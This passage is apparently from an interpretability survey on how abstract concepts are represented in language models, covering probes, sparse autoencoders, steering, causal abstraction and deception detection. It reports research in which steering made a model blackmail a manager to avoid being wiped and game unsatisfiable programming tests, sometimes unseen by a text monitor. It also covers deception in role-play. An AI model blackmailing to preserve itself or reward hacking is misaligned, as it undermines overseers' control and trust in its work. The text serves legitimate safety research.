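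In other cases, a concept stays readable but its encoding changes from layer to layer. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) trained probes to tell ordinary Greek word order from scrambled word order. Probes trained on layers 5 to 19 worked on many other layers. Probes trained on layers 20 to 31 did worse than chance on early layers, where they classified almost every sentence as ordinary. Separate probes at each layer can all succeed without revealing such a change, so researchers should also test each probe on the other layers.

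Depths are also hard to compare between models, because layer 12 is halfway through a 24-layer model but early in an 80-layer one. Some studies, including *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), therefore report results at fixed fractions of the network. This helps somewhat, since *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) found a weak match by relative depth even when one model read English books and another read the German translations. But when *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) learned the correspondence from data, each layer usually matched a mixture of layers in the other model, and the best matches often departed from relative depth. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) concludes that pairing layers by number is not meaningful,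 even among four models of the same general type.

A layer profile is most useful for deciding where to run other tests. The middle layers often generalise well, so it makes sense to try a crossed set there first, but it should also be run on a few earlier and later layers.

### How features split and absorb one another

The breadth of an SAE feature seems easier to establish, because researchers can look at everything that activates it. But breadth depends on the autoencoder as well as the model.

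A small dictionary might contain one feature for punctuation, which a larger dictionary might replace with separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. This is called feature splitting. The language model may still use the general concept, even though no feature in the larger dictionary represents it. *A is for Absorption* (2024) detects splitting with probes that can use only k features. For words that begin with L, the probe was much more accurate with two features than with one, which suggests that the concept had split. A second feature made little difference for words that begin with N.

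In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it covered. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words, such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the closest equivalent no longer responded to "Lily", because a new feature for that name responded to it instead.

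The penalty on total activation explains why this happens. Suppose the model represents "Lily" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for female words and one for the name. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction would need a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing along their sum would reconstruct "Lily" just as well with an activation of only √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the feature for female words stays inactive on "Lily". A fixed limit on the number of active features has the same effect, because the combined feature counts as one instead of two. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in larger and sparser autoencoders.

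Absorption can make a concept look less abstract than it is. If a researcher tests the female-word feature on stories about Lily, the feature will seem to miss the concept, even though the language model treats Lily as a female name.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent this. They put the features in a fixed order and require several groups from the start of the list to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Apart from a small extra term, the training loss is

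loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x is the activation and x̂_m is its reconstruction from the first m features. For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. If the feature for "Lily" is number 10,000, the two smallest groups can't use it, so they need the general feature to be active. In an artificial dataset with a known tree of features, parent features stayed active alongside their children, while those of an ordinary autoencoder switched off.

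The method made reconstruction slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the method does not guarantee the same features in every training run. A feature's place in the order is also an imperfect measure of breadth. The features that reduce reconstruction error most come first, which favours common patterns, so a feature for commas could come before one for justice.

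### Testing the hierarchies

Until recently, most evidence that SAE features form sensible hierarchies consisted of selected examples. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) set out seven requirements for such hierarchies and a way to measure each. They call the broader feature in a pair, such as *tennis*, the parent and the narrower one, such as *tennis racket*, the child.

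| Requirement | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | How similar the images that activate a feature are to each other |
| Hierarchical abstractness | How often the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the children of one parent are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
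| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent gets stronger as its strongest child does |

The last requirement can detect a form of absorption that the others can miss. Suppose the child *tennis racket* has strengths of 1, 2 and 3 on three images, and its parent *tennis* has strengths of 5, 4 and 3. The parent is always active and never weaker than the child, so implication and dominance are both 100%. But the correlation is −1, because the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, as opposed to hard absorption, where the parent switches off.

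The paper compares six types of SAE, each with about 6,140 features, trained on representations of photographs from three models (CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4). Only one type, H-SAE, has a built-in hierarchy. For the others, the paper links a parent feature to a child if at least 90% of the child's total activation occurs when the parent is also active. It then removes small groups and features with too many children. The table shows the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

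| Type of autoencoder | Features in the hierarchy | Levels | Features below the second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (TopK) | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Separate groups with different penalties (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka with nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka with nested sparsity limits | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy (H-SAE) | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Features chosen one at a time (MP-SAE) | 0 | – | – |

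Most of the hierarchies were therefore shallow. The ordinary autoencoder grouped related features well, with narrower children under broader parents, but the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. The nested-dictionary type, designed by Bussmann and colleagues, reduced hard absorption, but its parents were no more reliably abstract than a random choice. The type with nested sparsity limits, which reconstructs each activation several times with different numbers of active features, did best overall. Soft absorption remained a problem for every type that produced a hierarchy.

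H-SAE shows that a tidy feature hierarchy can be meaningless. Its parent and child features were active together as designed, but in almost every pair, the images that activated the child were *less* alike than those that activated the parent. One parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection to either.

About 1,700 of the 3,341 features in the deepest hierarchy were active on mostly the same images as their closest sibling, so some of the extra depth may consist of near-duplicates. The difference in abstractness was clear between the first two levels but not below them.

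The measure of abstractness can also fail to distinguish a broad feature from an incoherent one, since both respond to images that have little in common. Grandien and colleagues checked the measure against a human-made hierarchy of ImageNet photographs, and it ordered 94% of pairs correctly. But ImageNet categories are all coherent, so this check could not reveal the problem. High implication scores are not very informative either, because the researchers used almost the same quantity to build the hierarchies.

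One group, labelled *pool*, contained swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learns from captions, and the researchers attribute the grouping to the shared word. A feature can thus look broad because it follows an ambiguous word, which means it depends on surface form.

In a similar case, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explored features from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*. Features for food and electronic devices were mixed together in the early layers and formed separate groups in deeper ones. But a search for "fox" kept finding features about Fox News. This may reflect the search more than the model, because Yan and colleagues matched words to written descriptions of the features, and those descriptions contain the word "Fox".

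### Comparing a model's confusions with a human taxonomy

*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a model's mistakes fit a taxonomy made by people, so it doesn't need to build a hierarchy from features. It assumes that a model tends to confuse things it represents as similar.

Suppose an image classifier gives probabilities of 60% to oak, 20% to maple and 20% to willow. The method adds up the probabilities of all the classes under each broader category, so *tree* gets 100%. The classifier's output is uncertain about the species but not about whether the image shows a tree. If the same probabilities went to an elephant, a mushroom and a bus, moving up a level would leave them just as spread out.

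The main score, called abstraction match, is the drop in uncertainty:

abstraction match = H(narrow level) − H(broad level), with H = −Σ v · ln v

where v is the probability of each category at that level. In both examples, H is 0.95 at the narrow level. It falls to 0 for the trees and stays at 0.95 for the unrelated objects.

Boggust and colleagues tested a classifier with 67.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images in 20 broader categories. For images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping the classes as *people* removed 74% of the uncertainty. Most mistakes were more serious than confusing related classes. The model settled on one class or one broad category in nearly half of its decisions but only 18% of its mistakes. About half of the mistakes involved at least four unrelated concepts.

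The percentages should be compared with a baseline, because uncertainty falls one level up even for a classifier that has learned nothing. If a classifier gave all 100 classes the same probability, its uncertainty would be ln 100 = 4.61 over the classes and ln 20 = 3.00 over the 20 categories one level up, so the taxonomy would appear to explain 35% of its uncertainty. Repeating the calculation with randomly assigned categories would show how much of the 74% reflects a learned concept of people.

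A poor match can also result from the taxonomy itself. The classifier confused sharks, whales and dolphins, which makes sense for small pictures of large sea animals, but CIFAR-100 separates fish from aquatic mammals. It also divides vehicles into two categories, apparently just to keep five classes in each.

Abstraction alignment also works on language models. In one case, a model's top answer was wrong when the correct profession was "composer", but it assigned all of its probability to types of artist. An ordinary benchmark would miss this partial knowledge. However, the method examines only outputs, as a stand-in for internal representations. Two models could make the same mistakes for different reasons, so the method can suggest which concepts to look for inside a network but can't show whether they are there.

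### What breadth means for deception

Breadth matters for a deception detector because a feature for excuses about homework would miss financial scams. Even a general feature can have such gaps because of absorption, in which a narrower feature is active in its place. Suppose a deception feature is active on 900 of 1,000 varied lies, and 80 of the 100 it misses are romance scams that have their own feature. Using both features would raise coverage from 90% to 98%. Researchers looking for a general feature should therefore check whether many of the examples it misses are of the same type, and test it together with any narrower features that cover them.

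But a broad feature may cover the wrong things. A feature for crime and conflict would cover many kinds of deception, but it would also cover honest news reports and detective novels, so its breadth would only add false positives.

A hierarchy built from features that are active together can also make a correlation look like a category relationship. If 95% of the deceptive statements in a dataset are false, a falsehood feature could be active for 95% of a deception feature's total activation. The 90% rule would then wrongly make falsehood the parent of deception. Deception isn't a type of falsehood, because some deceptive statements are true. In a crossed dataset where half of the deceptive statements are true, the figure would fall to about 50% and the link would disappear.

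How well a detector matches a human taxonomy also depends on how the taxonomy is organised. A tree organised by truth would group lies with honest mistakes under *false statements*. A tree organised by intent would group lies with misleading truths, and honest mistakes with sincere true statements. A detector that constantly confused lies with honest mistakes would match the first tree well but be of little use for detecting deception.

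## Intervening to see whether the model uses the abstract representation

Most of the measures so far leave the network unchanged, so they can show that an activation contains a concept in an abstract form, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. Suppose one number in an activation is 1 for deceptive texts and 0 for honest ones, and every later layer gives that number a weight of zero. A probe could detect deception with 100% accuracy, but changing the number from 1 to 0 would not change the model's answer.

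A model could plausibly carry information it doesn't use, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added whether or not later layers use it. A lie detector can still work by reading an unused direction, just as a barometer can predict rain without causing it. But the detector's reading is then only correlated with lying, and further training or a new kind of prompt could break that correlation. To find out whether the model uses a representation, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

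### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching needs two prompts. A clean prompt might give the pairs hot–cold and big–small, followed by "clean", so that the right answer is "dirty". A corrupted prompt replaces the first word of each pair, giving house–cold and eagle–small, so that "clean" no longer has an obvious answer. The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
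2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the probability of "dirty".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one.
4. Record how much the probability of "dirty" rises.

A good control is to patch in an activation from a clean prompt about a different relation, such as plurals. If that raises the probability of "dirty" just as much, the activation carries something general, such as "continue the pattern", rather than the idea of an opposite.

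Ablation removes a representation instead of transplanting it. For a concept direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

If h is (3, 1) and v is (1, 0), removing the component of h along v leaves (0, 1). If the model's behaviour depends on the direction v, this removal should change the behaviour.

Steering adds the direction:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

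Both methods need a comparison with equally large changes along random directions. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts for about 1/4,096 of the squared length. If the concept direction accounts for 1%, ablating it removes about 41 times as much, and could do more damage for that reason alone. Such a difference in size may be why replacing ten random directions in *Beyond Language* had so little effect.

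Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) therefore steered three models on 200 neutral sentences, measured how far the next-token predictions moved (as a KL divergence), and compared directions at strengths that produced the same divergence. This stops a direction from appearing more effective simply because it is more disruptive, although equal disturbance on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the task.

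One of their experiments shows why the control matters. They steered the models towards "unknown" on factual questions that the models could decline to answer. On questions where a model had given a wrong answer that it rarely repeated when asked again, the refusal rate rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction. Steering towards "unknown" also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the wrong answers to questions that the model had got right on another attempt. The 11% is weak evidence that steering unlocked hidden knowledge, because the random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, and each model had only 33 to 71 such questions.

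Researchers should also test unrelated behaviours and general capability, for example with mathematics problems. A vector that stops a model from lying is much less interesting if it also leaves the model unable to write coherently. Retraining a model to change its geometry, as Zeng and Wang did, needs the same checks.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

In a 2026 paper, Opiełka and colleagues used patching to find the heads that drive a model's answers, and compared them with the invariant heads. They tested seven relations: opposites, categories, cause and effect, synonyms, translation, past tense and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. Each of the 21 combinations had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050 prompts for each of four models.

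They averaged each head's output over clean prompts and patched the average into corrupted ones. The causal effect of a head is

effect = P(right answer with the patch) − P(right answer without it)

If a patch raises the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 30%, the effect is 0.25. The researchers averaged this effect over relations and formats, then summed the outputs of the heads with the largest average effects to form a function vector. Earlier work introduced function vectors as compact encodings of a task, and later papers often treated them as encodings of the concept itself. For comparison, Opiełka and colleagues formed concept vectors from high-RSA heads, as in their 2025 paper.

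The table extends the earlier comparison of the top five heads to longer lists. The last column gives the overlap expected between two random sets of 100 heads, calculated from the total number of heads in each model.

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
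| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

Among the top 100 heads, the overlap is about three to seven times what chance predicts, so the two groups are somewhat related. Part of the excess probably arises because both groups are concentrated in similar layers. The lower part of the causal ranking is also unreliable, since only a few heads had a measurable effect.

Patching within one format might favour heads tied to that format, so the researchers also patched between formats in Llama 3.1 70B. The top five heads in each test included one to four of the original function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. But patches from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts had a maximum effect of only 0.01 to 0.02, so those rankings are weak evidence.

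Steering showed the difference between the two vectors. In one test, the prompt for Llama 3.1 70B contained three pairs of opposites, then two English words with their French translations, and then "salty". Without steering, the model gave "sa", the start of the French translation *salé*, a probability of 49%, and "sweet" a probability of 2%. The researchers then added an antonym vector from each of the three formats. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points.

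| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French opposites of *salé*, and the opening bracket starts each answer in the multiple-choice prompts. So the function vectors transferred the format along with the relation, and those from multiple-choice prompts transferred little else. Vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did, so these vectors probably carry some general signal for "foreign language".

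The concept vectors came much closer to representing only the relation. When the prompt was in Spanish, a concept vector from English prompts made the model favour the Spanish opposite, such as *muerto* ("dead") for *vivo* ("alive"). But concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, and the best results required multiplying the concept vectors by 10 or 15.

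Concept vectors also had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, while function vectors could still start the task. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors can strengthen a task that is already present but can't create one. Patching would therefore miss any head whose role is to amplify the relation, because the corrupted prompts no longer contain it.

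The paper offers two explanations for the split. The first is that concept-vector heads detect the relation and function-vector heads carry it out. Other models have a similar division, with some features that respond to any mention of a capital city and others that become active just before the model names one. The second is that the two groups work independently and the concept-vector heads are a backup. Networks are known to have backups that compensate when a main component fails, and the two groups could work in parallel because they are in similar layers.

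Patching a detecting head didn't restore the answer, as one might expect it to if detection feeds execution. But patching a single head may be too weak if detection is spread over many. Ablation could help show whether the concept-vector heads supply the function-vector heads or act as a backup. Removing the concept-vector heads should damage ordinary answers if they supply the function-vector heads, but if they are a backup, it should matter only when the function-vector heads are also removed.

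### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found that fairly abstract directions did have large effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 12 short stories about each emotion for each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and circumstances.

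To get a vector for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over its 1,200 stories, starting at the 50th token of each, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the directions that explained half of the variance in those activations, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. This reduced noise, although the main findings also held without it.

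This design crosses emotions with topics, but banning one set of telltale words can lead the model to use another. In the published samples, nervous characters wipe sweaty palms on their jeans or feel their hearts hammering. The same model wrote such phrases repeatedly, so a vector for "nervous" could partly represent those phrases.

Several tests address this worry. In one, the researchers wrote 12 user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, and the matching vector usually responded strongly. For example, a parent's message about their daughter's first steps activated the "happy" vector. However, some of the messages still contain related words. The "loving" message includes "grateful", and the "guilty" message ends with "I feel terrible".

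A stricter test changed only a number in the prompt. In one template, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose was either safe (1,000 mg) or life-threatening (8,000 mg). Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose, especially on the last token before the model's reply. The user sounds cheerful in both versions, so the vector must reflect the danger of the situation, not the tone of the message.

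Other comparisons showed the same progression through the layers. In one, a user said that a marriage had been going either "really hard" or "really good", then described an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers differed mainly at "hard" and "good", while late layers continued to differ through the description of the party. Early layers also responded to an emotion word whether the text said someone was "feeling" or "not feeling" the emotion, but late layers barely responded to the negated version. When a text referred back to one of two people, later layers reactivated the representation of that person's emotion. Early layers thus seem to encode the emotional connotations of individual words, and later ones the emotion relevant to what comes next.

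To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from explaining science to helping with fraud. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. An activity's score correlated at 0.71 with the activation of the "blissful" vector on that activity, and at −0.74 with the activation of the "hostile" vector. They then steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 50% chance of being preferred would rise to 77% with "blissful" and fall to 15% with "hostile".

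At the steering strength of 0.5, the added vector was large, half as long as a typical activation. When the model was asked to describe defrauding elderly people under "blissful" steering, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the shift in preferences may therefore come from steering interfering with how the model processes the activity. That interference alone would not push scores in opposite directions, though, and across 35 vectors the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the effect predicted from the unsteered activations.

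A follow-up comparing layers gives a clear example of information that can be read from a model but that the model does not use. The vectors correlated with preferences about equally well at almost every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Correlations alone would have given a researcher no reason to prefer those layers.

Much weaker steering changed a more worrying behaviour, blackmail. In the test scenario, the model plays a company's AI system and learns from emails that it will be wiped within minutes and that the manager in charge is having an affair. The researchers tested an earlier version of the model because the final one recognised the test too often. The earlier version blackmailed the manager in 22% of unsteered runs. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or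 adding "calm" reduced it to 0%.

The same vectors affected reward hacking, in which a model passes a programming test by exploiting it instead of solving the task. Over seven tasks with unsatisfiable tests, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength for "desperate" increased from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to about 10% as the strength for "calm" increased over the same range. In some runs steered towards "desperate", the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the cause.

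The "happy" and "sad" vectors both made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether the emotion is positive or negative. Many kinds of intervention might disrupt the blackmail, in which case the reductions from "calm" are weaker evidence of a specific effect than the increase from "desperate". A lower blackmail rate also doesn't always mean better behavior. At high strengths, "angry" lowered the rate partly because the model revealed the affair to the whole company.

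The table compares the study with the tests of abstraction and the controls described earlier.

| Test or control | Emotion study |
|---|---|
| Emotion word absent | Passed, though some messages contain related words |
| Words nearly constant, meaning changed | Passed in later layers |
| Stories compared with dialogues | Average R² of 0.66, but much lower for "calm" and "loving" |
| Different characters | Similar vectors for users, assistants and invented people |
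| Speaker compared with listener | Nearly orthogonal vectors |
| Other languages, images or speech | No test reported |
| Accuracy on left-out combinations (CCGP) | No test reported |
| Random directions of equal size | No test reported |
| General capability while steering | No test reported |

The nearly orthogonal vectors mean that the model encodes the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. As with the deceiver and the victim, this is arguably a sensible way to keep roles apart rather than a failure of abstraction. The weak agreement for "calm" is a bigger concern, because "calm" was one of the two main steering vectors and the blackmail and reward hacking tests used the version from stories.

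### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

The emotion vectors are differences between averages, which is a common choice for steering. A trained probe usually detects a concept better, but it can be a poor steering vector. Sadeghi and Becker call detection and steering different roles, and a small example shows why a direction can be good for one and poor for the other.

Suppose the first number in an activation is a text's deceptiveness (0 or 1) plus a score for its length, and the second number is the length score alone. The best probe, with direction (1, −1), subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels length and leaves deceptiveness. But deceptive and honest texts of the same length differ only in the first number, so the difference between their average activations is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would make the text more deceptive but also change the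 unrelated length score.

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, rescaled to length 1

Δμ is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how the numbers vary, separately and together, among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels this variation, and a large λ gives almost exactly the direction of Δμ. In the example, if λ equals the average variance per number, the direction is proportional to (2, −1), and if λ is ten times that, it is proportional to (11, −1).

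The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. Probing with the difference between averages reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference between averages. The best steering direction was closer to that difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer.

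How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best direction for probing had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ when the side effects were equal. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as Δμ, and a direction between the two was 27 to 56% stronger. That gain shrank or disappeared when the same texts were used for both probing and steering. The directions came from a formula, so trained probes might behave somewhat differently.

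Steering can also look successful only because of how researchers measure it. Adding αw to an activation raises a linear probe's score at that layer by exactly α‖w‖², whatever the model does next. *RAPTOR* (2026) reports near-perfect control of its probes' readings, but some settings required a steering strength α as high as 249, compared with medians of about 4 to 12. *RAPTOR* also reports a judge's sentiment scores for the generated text, which are better evidence because they don't depend on the probe.

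A failed steering experiment is weak evidence that the model doesn't use a representation. The "blissful" vector would have seemed unused to anyone who steered only outside the middle layers, as would the concept vectors to anyone who used only prompts without examples. A truthfulness probe may steer badly because it points partly away from the direction the model uses. The model may also have a backup mechanism or encode the concept nonlinearly. The failure shows only that one direction, at one layer and strength, did not have the expected effect on one kind of prompt. Repeating the test with Δμ, at several layers and strengths, would make a negative result more convincing.

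Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on it, because a strong push may create activations that never occur in normal use. The evidence for normal reliance is stronger if weak steering has an effect, ablating the direction has the opposite effect, and the direction's natural activation predicts the behaviour.

### Causal abstraction and its limits

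Patching and steering test one representation at a time. Causal abstraction is a more ambitious approach that tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm, including its intermediate steps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, explain it with a task that takes four items and asks whether two comparisons give the same result:

answer = (item 1 equals item 2) equals (item 3 equals item 4)

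A plausible algorithm checks whether the left pair and the right pair each match, then compares the two results. To see whether a network works this way, researchers use an interchange intervention. Suppose the main input is A, A, B, C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "false". In a second input, the left pair is A, B, which doesn't match. If the algorithm used the second input's result for the left pair, neither pair would match and the answer would become "true". The researchers take the part of the network's activation that they think holds this result, copy it from the second run into the first, and check whether the network's answer also changes to "true".

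Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The swaps can also test for abstraction if the two runs use inputs with different surface forms. For example, a value computed from a French text would have to produce the matching output when inserted into a run on an English text.

The value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually have to learn where it is. Distributed alignment search trains a map that re-expresses the activation in new coordinates, some of which should hold the value. It swaps those coordinates with those from another input and converts the result back into an activation. Training adjusts the map until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's, and researchers then test the map on new examples. The original version allows only rotations and reflections, in line with the linear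 representation hypothesis.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. One of these is that different inputs always produce different activations. The map can then act like a lookup table that identifies both inputs in an intervention from their activations and substitutes activations that lead to the required answer. The algorithm can therefore fit even if nothing in the network resembles its steps.

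The theorem shows only that such a map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. In practice, learning one was feasible. The researchers used sentences about two people, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the network has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm first determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the answer. With a flexible nonlinear map, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on test examples, even though they couldn't do the task.

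In the four-item task, however, an algorithm that first copies item 1 fit poorly, staying near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size of their nonlinear map, since the information about item 1 did seem to be present.

A powerful enough map, like a powerful enough probe, can supply the structure it is meant to find. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks and comparisons with randomised networks address this problem for probes, and both can be applied to these maps. In the largest Pythia model tested, with 410 million parameters, a flexible map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, and even before training began. A linear map came close to that accuracy only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to name the right person.

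## What deception probes and features respond to

Intervening on a direction can show that a model uses it, but not that "deception" is the right name for it. The name depends on the examples used to find or interpret the direction, and researchers label those examples in different ways.

A falsehood is a statement that isn't true, whatever the speaker believes. A liar states something they believe is false. Traditional definitions of lying also require an intention to deceive, but some research on language models drops this condition because nobody has settled what intention means for a model. A speaker can also deceive with a true statement. For example, a pupil may truthfully say "my dog loves chewing paper" to mislead the teacher about what happened to the homework.

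*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, defined as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. The pupil who blames a dog she doesn't own to try to escape punishment meets this definition.

### A formal test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show how to infer an agent's aims from its choices. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it once that outcome was guaranteed. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed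 anyway, so its loss was a foreseen side effect.

The formal version compares the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative policy π̂:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when the outcomes Y are fixed as they would be under π

Y has to be the smallest set of outcomes for which this holds, which excludes side effects. The full definition also limits the guarantee to cases where the action makes a difference, so that lucky accidents don't count as intended.

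Suppose escaping punishment is worth 10 to the pupil, and the discomfort of telling the story subtracts 1. Blaming the dog is then worth 9, and saying nothing is worth 0. If the teacher were certain to believe the story anyway, saying nothing would be worth 10. Blaming the dog would then be no better than saying nothing (9 ≤ 10), so she intended the teacher to believe the story.

The test identifies the beliefs that a speaker wants to cause. A pupil whose dog really did eat her homework would also pass it, because she wants the teacher to believe her. To establish deceptive intent, researchers must also show that the speaker thinks those beliefs are false.

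*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the idea to a game in which one player is either strong or weak and chooses to defend or retreat. The other player sees this choice and decides whether to attack. Because the first player is rarely weak, its best policy is to defend every time, which makes it look strong. If the second player were never going to attack, the first player would choose the honest policy and retreat when weak. Its bluff is therefore intended to prevent an attack.

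Ward and colleagues also give a purely behavioural test of intention that needs no utilities. Under this test, an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to the user.

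The same test can give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Researchers usually guarantee an outcome for a language model by adding words to the prompt, and those words can have other effects. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and formal versions agree for an agent that always maximises its utility, however its environment changes, and that switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Language models meet these conditions approximately at best.

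### Why a model's beliefs and aims are hard to label

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining works, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. One way to place the dog on this scale is to see whether it changes its strategy when its owner is clearly sceptical. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably at the dog's level, since nothing suggests that its answers are meant to give those users any particular belief.

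Role-play makes deception labels even less reliable. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure and described its own rigid posture and steady voice in the style of a novel. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

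Apparent deception can also come from following instructions too literally. In another test, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said the right answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Since it disclosed this immediately, it was probably not trying to deceive the user. The wrong letter may have been a compromise between refusing and following the instruction to give a single letter.

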